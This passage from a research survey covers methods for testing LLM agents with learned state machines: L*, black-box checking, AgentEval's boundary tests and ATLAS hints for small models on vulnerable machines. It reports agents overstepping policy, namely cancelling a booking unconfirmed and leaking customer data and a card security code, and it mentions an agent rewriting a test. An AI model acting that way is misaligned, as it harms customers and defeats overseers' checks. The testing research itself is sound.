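These aims draw on the same testing budget. If the agent ran the tests before its first edit, that would add a new arrow to the model, but the behaviour is harmless. An edit that rewrites a test is a serious failure, but it has the symbol EDIT and follows an arrow already in the model, so a tester who only counted new arrows would not look for it.

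### Learning by asking questions

Gold's theorem limits what a learner can recover from logs alone, but a learner that can run the system on inputs of its choice can recover more. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, relies on a *teacher* that answers two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether a particular sequence belongs to the language, and an *equivalence query* tests whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is incorrect, the teacher returns a *counterexample*, a sequence on which the machine and the real system differ.

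Suppose a coding harness accepts a submission only if the agent has edited the code and run the tests since its last edit, and the learner doesn't know this rule. For a membership query, it resets the harness, performs a sequence of EDIT and TEST steps, and tries to submit. L* then works as follows:

1. It tries to submit after no steps, after EDIT and after TEST. The harness refuses each time, so the simplest machine has one state and always refuses.
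2. An equivalence query on this machine returns the counterexample EDIT, TEST, after which the harness accepts.
3. L* looks for beginnings that it has wrongly treated as the same. The harness refuses a submission both after no steps and after EDIT. If a TEST follows, it still refuses in the first case but accepts in the second, so the two beginnings must lead to different states.
4. L* fills in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending. Rows with identical answers become one state. Here there are three: nothing edited, edited but untested, and tested since the last edit. A second equivalence query confirms the machine.

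This takes 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. Alergia also compares what follows different beginnings, but it can use only the continuations in the logs, while L* can query any that are missing.

*A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Angluin's original algorithm. According to *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026), L#, one of the faster versions, needs a number of queries polynomial in the number of states, the number of inputs and the length of the longest counterexample.

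These guarantees assume a perfect teacher, which real systems don't have. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) explains that in practice membership queries become tests, and a large batch of further tests replaces each equivalence query. The learned machine is then certain to match the system only on the tested sequences. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a finite number of membership answers generally cannot identify the whole language.

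### Black-box checking

*Black-box checking*, which Peled and colleagues introduced in 1999, combines L* with a rule that the system should obey. A program searches the current model for a path that breaks the rule, and the tester tries that path on the real system. If the system also breaks the rule, the tester has found a fault. If it doesn't, the model is wrong, and L* uses the path as a counterexample to improve it. If no path in the model breaks the rule, the tester looks for other differences between the model and the system.

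Suppose an airline agent must ask for confirmation before it cancels a booking. In some logged runs, the customer confirms and then asks to see the booking again, so the agent shows it and then cancels. A machine with one state per symbol therefore has an arrow from SHOW_BOOKING to CANCEL. Other runs start with SHOW_BOOKING, so the machine also contains a path to CANCEL with no confirmation, although no run took it.

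The tester opens a new session, asks to see a booking and then asks to cancel it. If the agent cancels at once, the fault is real. If it asks for confirmation, the model needs two SHOW_BOOKING states, one for before confirmation and one for after. Paths that join parts of different runs are a weakness when an auditor reads the model as a description, but in testing each one takes a single test to check and leads to either a confirmed fault or a better model.

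### Why language-model agents are harder to query

The harness in the L* example gives the same answer every time. A language-model agent might ask for confirmation in 95 sessions and not ask in the next five, so a membership query no longer has a yes-or-no answer. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes versions of L* that handle random systems by repeating queries and comparing the results with statistical tests. At 185 runs per query, enough to estimate a probability to within 0.1, the 11 membership queries for a three-state machine would take about 2,000 runs. Black-box checking has the same problem, since one session in which the agent asks for confirmation doesn't show that it always will.

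Each query also has to start from the same initial state. Resetting a small program takes milliseconds, but an agent's run may involve hundreds of model calls, and afterwards someone must restore its files, databases and accounts. Muškardin notes that slow or laborious resets can rule out active learning, although some algorithms don't need resets.

The third difficulty is that L* tries every input symbol in every state, but people can write anything to an agent. A tester can group messages into symbols, but two messages with the same symbol may get different reactions. Muškardin warns that grouping errors like this look like randomness in the system. If an agent always refuses a blunt request for a refund and always grants a polite one, a learner with a single symbol for both would model the decision as random.

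### AgentEval: testing a conversation at its checkpoints

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, point out that a conversational agent does not answer L*'s queries, and they set a more modest goal. Their tool, AgentEval, tests *workflow boundaries*, which are points where a correct agent must check something before it continues, such as asking a customer to confirm a cancellation. AgentEval can only chat with the agent and open new sessions. It has no access to the agent's prompts, tool calls or database. It works in four stages:

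1. **Exploration.** A language model plays the customer, usually in 12 sessions of up to six turns. The first four sessions follow a fixed plan: ask what the agent can do, complete two ordinary requests, and repeat an earlier request to see whether the agent reacts in the same way. Before each later session, the model reads the traces so far and picks a behaviour that they barely cover.
2. **Mining.** The model writes a list of activities, such as "request confirmation", and labels each of the agent's replies with one of them. The activities become the nodes of a directly-follows graph, with the customer's actions written on the arrows.
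3. **Test writing.** The program works through the nodes a few at a time. For each group, the model writes tests that disturb the conversation near those nodes, until there are 50. A test might confirm a cancellation before the agent has asked, or press for one that the agent has just refused. If the test needs earlier turns, its instructions first retrace the route to the node.
4. **Running and judging.** The model carries out each test in a new session. A separate judge then compares the conversation with the test's written criteria and returns pass, fail or inconclusive.

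AgentEval also writes up to 50 *functional tests*, which replay successful requests from the exploration stage and don't use the graph.

The published graph for the airline agent has 46 activities and 54 arrows. Twelve sessions of six turns contain at most 72 replies, so the average activity appeared fewer than twice. The graph is useful as a list of places to test, but its frequencies mean little. AgentEval builds the graph only once, so the test results don't influence which tests come next.

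Lin and colleagues tried AgentEval on four customer-service agents from tau3-bench, the successor to tau2-bench, and repeated the experiment five times. A different language model, with access to the agents' source code, policies and databases, audited the tests. It rejected badly formed ones and counted how many different boundaries the rest covered. The table compares AgentEval with three simpler ways to write the boundary tests. The last column gives the number of test runs in which people confirmed a real fault, totalled over all four agents and five repetitions.

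| Basis for the tests | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Banking | Runs with a confirmed fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 36.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 39.0 | 32 |
| A random turn in the traces | 31.2 | 31.6 | 28.0 | 36.2 | 39 |
| Traces and a summary of the graph | 41.0 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 37.4 | 21 |
| Each node of the graph (AgentEval) | 46.0 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 43 |

Working through the graph's nodes one by one covered the most boundaries for every agent, but on Telecom its lead over using traces alone was much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Adding a summary of the graph to the prompt did not consistently help, so the gain seems to come from visiting every node.

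The graph had less effect on the number of faults found. Tests based on random turns covered the fewest boundaries but exposed 39 faults, compared with 43 for AgentEval, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment is good evidence that a mined graph spreads tests more widely, but it doesn't show whether the graph helps to find more faults.

Some of the faults were serious. The airline agent cancelled an \$8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, and the customer withdrew the request in the next message. The retail agent refused to discuss another customer's order but revealed that customer's user ID, city and ZIP code. When a tester gave the wrong details for a replacement debit card, the banking agent read out the correct ones, including the security code.

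The reported false-alarm rates for boundary tests, 3% to 7%, are probably too low because they rely on the auditor's labels. When the judge and the auditor agreed that a boundary test had exposed a fault, people confirmed it in only 43 of 81 runs. Counting the other 38 as false alarms would roughly double the rate. For functional tests, people confirmed the fault in 43 of 69 runs.

Lin and colleagues also planted 89 faults in existing conversations, and the judge noticed 74 of them on average. The tests exposed 28 of 32 agents given an altered policy and 17 of 29 given a faulty tool. Detection rates for unknown faults are likely to be lower, because the group planted only faults that could show up in a conversation and were relevant to an existing test. A full round of boundary testing took between 0.6 and 1.8 hours per agent, about the same as without the graph.

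### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers have run the full loop in reinforcement learning, where agents act in simulators that need little compute and are easy to reset. Most of their models describe the environment rather than the agent, so a program can use them to plan a route to a chosen situation.

*Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) presents CASTLE, a method that alternates between learning a model and sampling new runs. CASTLE starts with 2,500 runs by a trained agent and groups similar situations into clusters, which serve as symbols. A version of Alergia that treats actions and observations separately then learns a Markov decision process. A program uses this model to calculate which action in each state gives the best chance of success. CASTLE follows those actions in the simulator for 50 runs,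 adds the new traces to the old ones and learns the model again, for up to 25 rounds.

In Lunar Lander, the final models had about 1,100 states. Plans calculated from them landed the craft 81% of the time when people chose the clustering features, and 35% of the time when an algorithm chose them. On Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, a model with 213 states reached an average score of 195, the usual threshold for solving the task.

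Plans that work in the simulator show that the model is accurate along their routes. They reveal less about its accuracy elsewhere, because CASTLE always plans to reach the goal and its new traces come mostly from those routes. Tappler and colleagues also don't compare these runs with an equal number of extra runs by the original agent, so we can't tell how much choosing the runs helped.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues use a similar loop to avoid danger while an agent is still learning. After each round of exploration, they learn a new model of the environment and calculate how likely each action is to keep the agent safe over the next few steps. A *shield* then blocks any action whose chance of staying safe is too far below that of the best action available. The shield blocks nothing in the first round because there is no data yet, so the agent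 has to run into some dangers before the shield can prevent them. That is acceptable in a simulator but not for an agent with access to real bank accounts.

Testers can also use a learned environment model to set up tests of an existing agent. In *differential testing*, a tester gives two systems the same input and looks for differences. Muškardin's version uses the model to steer a run into a chosen region of the environment, then lets the agent under test finish it. Repeating this with a second agent shows which fails more often from there. Muškardin applied the method to Lunar Lander and Cartpole agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. The later conference paper, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), reports significant differences in how often paired agents failed.

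This method can test an agent in situations it would rarely reach on its own. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does something similar without a learned automaton, by placing agents that play Super Mario Bros. in states close to failure. A tester could do the same with coding agents by giving a half-broken repository to two language models in the same harness. The tester would need to run each model many times, because the agents' behaviour is random and a single difference between them proves little. *Learning from the Test* (2026), a differential testing method, assumes that both the agent and its environment are deterministic, which is rarely true of language-model agents.

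*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) directly tested whether looking for unfamiliar behaviour finds more failures in reinforcement learning agents. Its tool repeatedly alters the starting conditions of a simulation. It keeps an altered start for further changes if the agent earned less reward or if the run's sequence of states was unfamiliar according to a statistical model of earlier runs. The paper reported that searching for unfamiliar sequences helped to find more crashes.

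Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found errors in MDPFuzz's original code. In one task, the tool stored the final states of runs as if they were starting conditions. They rewrote the tool and ran 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks, with and without the model of unfamiliarity. The version without the model found at least as many failures on every task, with 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in a driving simulator. Like the AgentEval results, this suggests that tests which cover more behaviour do not necessarily expose more faults.

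### Why the agent's own model cannot be the judge

The main objection to using a model mined from an agent is that it describes what the agent does, even if that behaviour is wrong. If a coding agent always submits its work without testing it, the model has no TEST state, so a run that skips testing matches the model and a run that includes a test would look like an anomaly.

In traditional model-based testing, engineers write the model from the requirements, so a mismatch between the model and the program points to a fault. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a mined model can guide the choice of tests but cannot judge correctness. The pass-or-fail decision needs a separate standard, which testers call an *oracle*. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

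$$O(x,\pi) = TC(\mathrm{exec}(x,\pi)).$$

Here $x$ is the starting situation, $\pi$ is the agent, $\mathrm{exec}(x,\pi)$ is the record of the resulting run, and $TC$ is a criterion that returns 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The learned model can help choose $x$, but $TC$ must come from another source.

AgentEval only partly meets this requirement. It judges the agent in a separate step, but the same language model judges, writes the tests and plays the customer, so it may misinterpret a situation the same way in all three roles. The functional tests also take their expected values from what the agent said during exploration. If the agent quoted a wrong price then, that price becomes the expected value, and a corrected agent would fail the test. The judge is also given only the conversation, so it would miss a tool that silently changed a refund amount.

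Unusual behaviour is a poor substitute for an oracle, so MDPFuzz checks for crashes instead. When Pang and colleagues forced a driving agent to steer hard left or right at a random 10% of moments, only 2.3% of the runs ended in a crash. An oracle that flagged every unusual action would have raised a false alarm in almost every run.

Where no such obvious failure exists, someone has to write down what counts as one. In *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026) propose *contracts*, which are rules that a program can check against a trace. For example, a contract might require a verification step shortly before any action with side effects. They also propose searching, within a fixed budget, for small changes to the input that make the agent break a contract, but they have not yet reported results. Testers could use a mined model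 to choose where to search and the contracts to identify failures. Contracts cover only what someone thought to write, and a person or a language model would still have to judge questions such as whether a reply misled a customer.

A failed test is also weak evidence about the agent if the task was impossible. Betten and colleagues run each test with several agents and keep it only if at least one passes. They score its difficulty as the share of agents that fail it, so a test that four out of five agents fail scores 0.8. A test that all five fail scores zero because it may have no solution.

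Once people have approved the behaviour a mined model describes, the model can serve as a standard for judging later versions of the agent. If they have checked one version and found it sound, any new arrow in the next version's model is worth examining. Sharma and colleagues' method also relies on human approval, because it learns required steps from approved runs.

### Reaching what the model has never seen

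A learned model has no arrows to situations that are missing from its logs, so it cannot rank them as rare, uncertain or risky, but it can give a rough idea of how much is missing. The standard Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the share of past observations whose kind appeared exactly once. Runs A, B and C contain 23 transitions, and only the one from TEST to giving up occurred exactly once, so the estimate is 1/23, or about 4%.

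For AgentEval's airline graph, the estimate is much higher. Twelve sessions of at most six turns contain no more than 60 transitions. If 54 of these are distinct, at least 48 occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next transition is new is at least 80%. Ordinary customers would probably produce fewer new transitions, because AgentEval searched for new behaviour. Even so, the graph must leave out much of what the agent can do.

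Varying known cases does not reliably reach the gaps either. In Mazouni and Gotlieb's study, the Lunar Lander agent failed from only about 0.5% of starting conditions. The failures clustered in certain regions, which should have helped a search that builds on earlier results, but both versions of the tool did no better than random testing.

Documents can reveal some behaviours that the logs lack. AgentEval's functional tests covered 95% of the documented behaviours of the airline and retail agents but only 72% of the banking agent's. A developer who has the banking policy can compare it with the mined graph and write tests for the 28% that AgentEval missed. AgentEval cannot do this from the chat window. Neither the policy nor the graph would reveal how the agent reacts to an odd phrase that nobody has tried. To find such reactions, a tester has to reserve some tests for inputs chosen without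 the model, such as random variations and attacks devised by people.

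## Guiding one agent with a model learned from another

Besides helping a tester choose tests, a learned model can guide an agent through a task by suggesting its next action. This could be useful when the model is learned from a much more capable agent than the one it guides. In the ATLAS experiment, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned Markov chains from runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model with 284 billion parameters. They then used the chains to guide two small models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that can run on a consumer graphics card.

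### From probabilities to advice

A Markov chain gives the probability of each next state, but the agent can't just pick the best one, because each state in an ATLAS chain combines an action with its result and the agent controls only the action. For example, after an edit, the best next state for the coding agent is a test that passes, but the agent can only choose to run the test.

One reasonable rule is to compare actions by their average chance of success. Let $P(a,o \mid s)$ be the probability that action $a$ with result $o$ follows state $s$, and let $V(s_{a,o})$ be the chance of eventual success from the state that this leads to. The chance of success after choosing $a$ is then

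$$V(s,a) = \sum_o \frac{P(a,o \mid s)}{P(a \mid s)}\, V(s_{a,o}).$$

The fraction is the probability of each result once the agent has chosen the action. The absorbing-chain calculation gives the values of $V(s_{a,o})$.

Suppose 100 runs by a strong coding agent reach a repeated error. In 60 of them the agent edits again, and 6 of those runs (10%) eventually pass. In the other 40 it goes back to searching, and 20 (50%) pass. The best suggestion is therefore to search, although the agent edits more often.

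This advice could still be wrong. The strong agent may have searched mainly when the bug was easy. If so, searching did not cause the higher pass rate. The 50% also applies only if the strong agent continues the run after the search. A weaker agent that receives one suggestion and then works alone will probably do worse.

### The ATLAS experiment

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared four ways of turning a chain into hints, which they call transfer modes:

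- **Common path:** a program lists the most common steps that lead to success.
- **Minimal:** a larger language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads a summary of the chain and writes a plan of two or three steps.
- **Guided:** the same larger model writes a longer guide, with a general strategy, up to five steps and suggestions for exploring.
- **Dynamic:** a program follows the run through the chain and suggests one action at a time.

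In the dynamic mode, the program starts each turn by picking a promising action from the current state. It gives the small model a one-line hint with feedback on the last step, a suggested command and a reminder to explore. The small model then issues a command, and a second call to the same model matches the command and its output to the chain's categories. The program moves to the corresponding state, so the small model doesn't have to remember where it is in a plan.

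The group ran each small model five times on each of the 12 vulnerable machines in every mode, for 60 runs per condition. The goal and the 20-turn limit were the same as for the larger model.

| Hints | 8B model: successful runs | 8B model: machines solved | 14B model: successful runs | 14B model: machines solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Common path | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Minimal | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
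| Guided | 5 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| Dynamic | 17 | 4 | 23 | 6 |

The dynamic mode worked best for both models. With it, the 14B model solved half of the machines at least once, although only 38% of its runs succeeded. The 8B model succeeded in only one run with the common-path mode, compared with three without hints. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest that the mode's long hints were hard for a small model to process, but a difference of two runs in 60 could easily be due to chance.

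All four modes used the same chains, so the 8B model's range of 1 to 17 successes must come mainly from how the hints were prepared and delivered.

### What the experiment leaves open

With dynamic hints, the 8B model succeeded in 17 of its 20 runs on four machines and in none of its 40 runs on the other eight. Five runs on the same machine therefore add little more information than one, so the effective sample size is closer to 12, the number of machines, than to 60, the number of runs.

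Dynamic hints improved the 14B model's results on five or six machines and worsened them on none. A sign test gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.06, which is the probability that chance alone would produce such a one-sided result. The 8B model improved on three or four machines but failed on one that it had solved without hints. The four machines that it solved with dynamic hints were all among the six that the 14B model solved with them, so the hints for those four were probably good.

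A larger limitation is that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned and tested each chain on the same machine, so the hints could include the particular file or setting that mattered there. The experiment shows that a small model can reproduce some of a larger model's solutions to known problems, but it didn't test whether the hints would help on a new machine.

Results from other systems suggest that whether stored knowledge transfers to new tasks depends on how specific it is. In *PreAct*, Li (2026) turned successful runs into state machines that check the screen before each action and repeat a task without calling a language model. On web tasks, repeating a task this way was 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving it again. But when Li applied machines from six desktop tasks to 30 unseen ones, the agent solved about 56% of them, compared with 67% in a single pass without the stored machines. That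 single pass is a rough baseline, but there is no sign that the stored machines helped.

More general instructions transferred better. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to extract short routines, called workflows, from successful runs and replace details such as product names with placeholders. On a set of WebArena tasks, each from a different template, an agent with these workflows succeeded 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.5% for an agent that saw web pages in the same format but had no workflows.

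The ATLAS experiment also didn't test hints drawn from raw traces, so we can't tell how much the state machine contributed. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro could have written a plan directly from a few successful logs, or a program could have suggested the commands from one successful run in order.

Two studies that included comparable controls found little or no benefit from added structure. When Li removed the screen checks and replayed each program as a fixed script, the agent solved an average of 0.67 fewer of 15 phone tasks across three paired trials, too few to rule out chance. On web tasks, the full system and a tool that replays recorded actions without checking the screen both solved an average of 6.25 out of 12 tasks. Both could call the agent again when they had nothing usable to replay.

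Wang, Mao and colleagues compared their workflows with whole runs, after removing only duplicates and invalid steps from the runs. Task success on WebArena was 35.5% with the workflows and 35.6% with the whole runs. On Mind2Web, 4.8% of tasks were fully correct with the workflows and 2.0% with the whole runs. Neither study learned a Markov chain from many runs, so the benefit could be larger in ATLAS, but only a direct comparison would show whether it is.

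The dynamic mode also differed from the others in several ways. It included measures against repeated commands and dead ends, which could help a small model even without a chain, since small models often repeat themselves, as the loop ratios in *TIDE* showed. It also gave feedback and used an extra model call every turn. A better test would keep all of these features in every condition and vary only whether the suggested command came from the chain or from a single successful log.

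That test should also use machines that were left out of learning. Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) used this kind of separation for web agents in *JEF-Hinter*. They had a large language model write short hints from successful and failed runs, then tested the hints on different goals. In a stricter setting, they excluded all hints drawn from the task being tested. They report that an agent with their hints did better than one without any.

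### Predicting the next step

Cho and colleagues more directly compared ways of presenting a state machine, but they measured prediction accuracy rather than task success. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the symbols from the first part of a run and asked it to predict the next one. The table shows its accuracy with different background information in the prompt, measured on 1,095 steps from the retail tasks of tau2-bench.

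| Background information | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Full graph and common continuations | 49.2% |
| Full graph, successful runs only | 50.3% |
| Full graph | 52.2% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 52.9% |
| Short list of likely next steps | 65.1% |

The short list gives the probability of each next step from the current state and up to 15 common multi-step continuations. The prompt with the full graph and continuations contains much the same information, plus the rest of the state machine. Leaving out the rest of the machine raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

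Cho's group chose the short format because it did best on these retail tasks, so the 65.1% is probably somewhat inflated. But the format also beat Agent Workflow Memory on the seven other collections they tested, by margins ranging from 0.8 points on the airline tasks to 25.3 on SWE-smith, where the short format got a perfect score.

The perfect score is hard to reconcile with the group's other results. In the SWE-smith logs, more than one symbol can follow a given symbol, so a machine with one state per symbol can't always predict the next one. A neural network trained on whole sequences from the same logs was right 85.8% of the time. Without SWE-smith, the largest margin is 17.1 points.

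The version of Agent Workflow Memory in this comparison was also much simpler than the original. Cho's group rebuilt it from sequences of symbols that were common in successful runs, and their example prompt lists ten, each 17 to 20 steps long. The original workflows also describe the goal, the state of the page and the reasoning behind each action. Wang, Mao and colleagues designed them to help an agent act. Across all of WebArena, task success was 35.5% with the workflows and 15.0% without them, for agents that saw pages in the same format. The prediction test therefore doesn't show that a state machine would help an agent more than the original workflows.

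Some correct predictions give no information about the agent's decisions, because the log format determines the next symbol. In the group's example, after the agent asks a tool for the details of an order, the next symbol is always the tool's reply.

Even when the agent has a choice, its most likely step may be a poor one. After the repeated error in the coding example, the agent edits in 60 of the 100 runs, so an accurate model would predict EDIT, although SEARCH would be the better step. The problem would be worse with the SWE-agent logs, because most of those runs failed. ATLAS avoids part of this problem by marking which runs succeeded, so its program can look for paths to success.

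Prediction may not require a language model. A program that always picked the most common next symbol was right on 72.6% of the 10,207 retail steps in the full validation set. GPT-4.1-mini scored 65.1% on a smaller sample, even with the probabilities in its prompt.

### How much of a model to show

In both studies, the language models did best when they were given only the part of the state machine that applied to the current step. This is probably because a program can then keep track of the current state and look up what usually follows, whereas a language model given the whole graph or a long plan has to find the relevant part itself. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observed that small models lost track of their place in multi-step plans.

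The results in ATLAS suggest that a hint's relevance to the current step matters more than its length. The minimal plans had only two or three steps, but the 8B model succeeded in 5 runs with them and in 17 with dynamic hints. The 14B model did better with the longer guides than with the minimal plans, although that difference could be chance.

Wang, Mao and colleagues found further signs of this. When they added extracts of web-page code to the descriptions in their workflows, the share of correct steps fell from 34.6% to 32.9%. The extracts were long and lacked the correct page element 47% of the time. In another test, an agent could run a whole workflow as a single action. This can fail on a flight-booking site, where typing "New York" may bring up a list of nearby airports. An agent running a fixed sequence continues without reading the list, while a system that updates its state after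 every step can respond to it.

*Skills* are written instructions that an agent can consult during a task, and evidence on how long they should be is mixed. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that expert-written skills raised success by an average of 16.6 percentage points and that concise skills worked better than exhaustive ones. Earlier results from the same benchmark, reported in the survey *SoK* (2026), showed a gain of 18.8 points from focused guidance and a loss of 2.9 points from exhaustive documentation. But *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), a controlled experiment with two language models, found much smaller differences between levels of detail. The large gaps in the benchmark may partly reflect what the documents covered as well as their length.

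The dynamic mode, which shows one step at a time, needs an extra model call every turn to identify the current state. If that call picks the wrong state, the next hint will be for a different situation. Nekoei and colleagues describe an option that uses less compute, in which the system retrieves a few hints once, based on the goal, and the agent chooses among them as it works. Li's system returns control to the agent when the screen doesn't match the expected state. A guidance system could likewise give no hint when it can't match a step to the chain.

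The best format may also depend on the language model that receives the hints. Both studies gave them to small models, which have the most trouble with long instructions. A stronger model might be able to use the full graph, or might need no hints.
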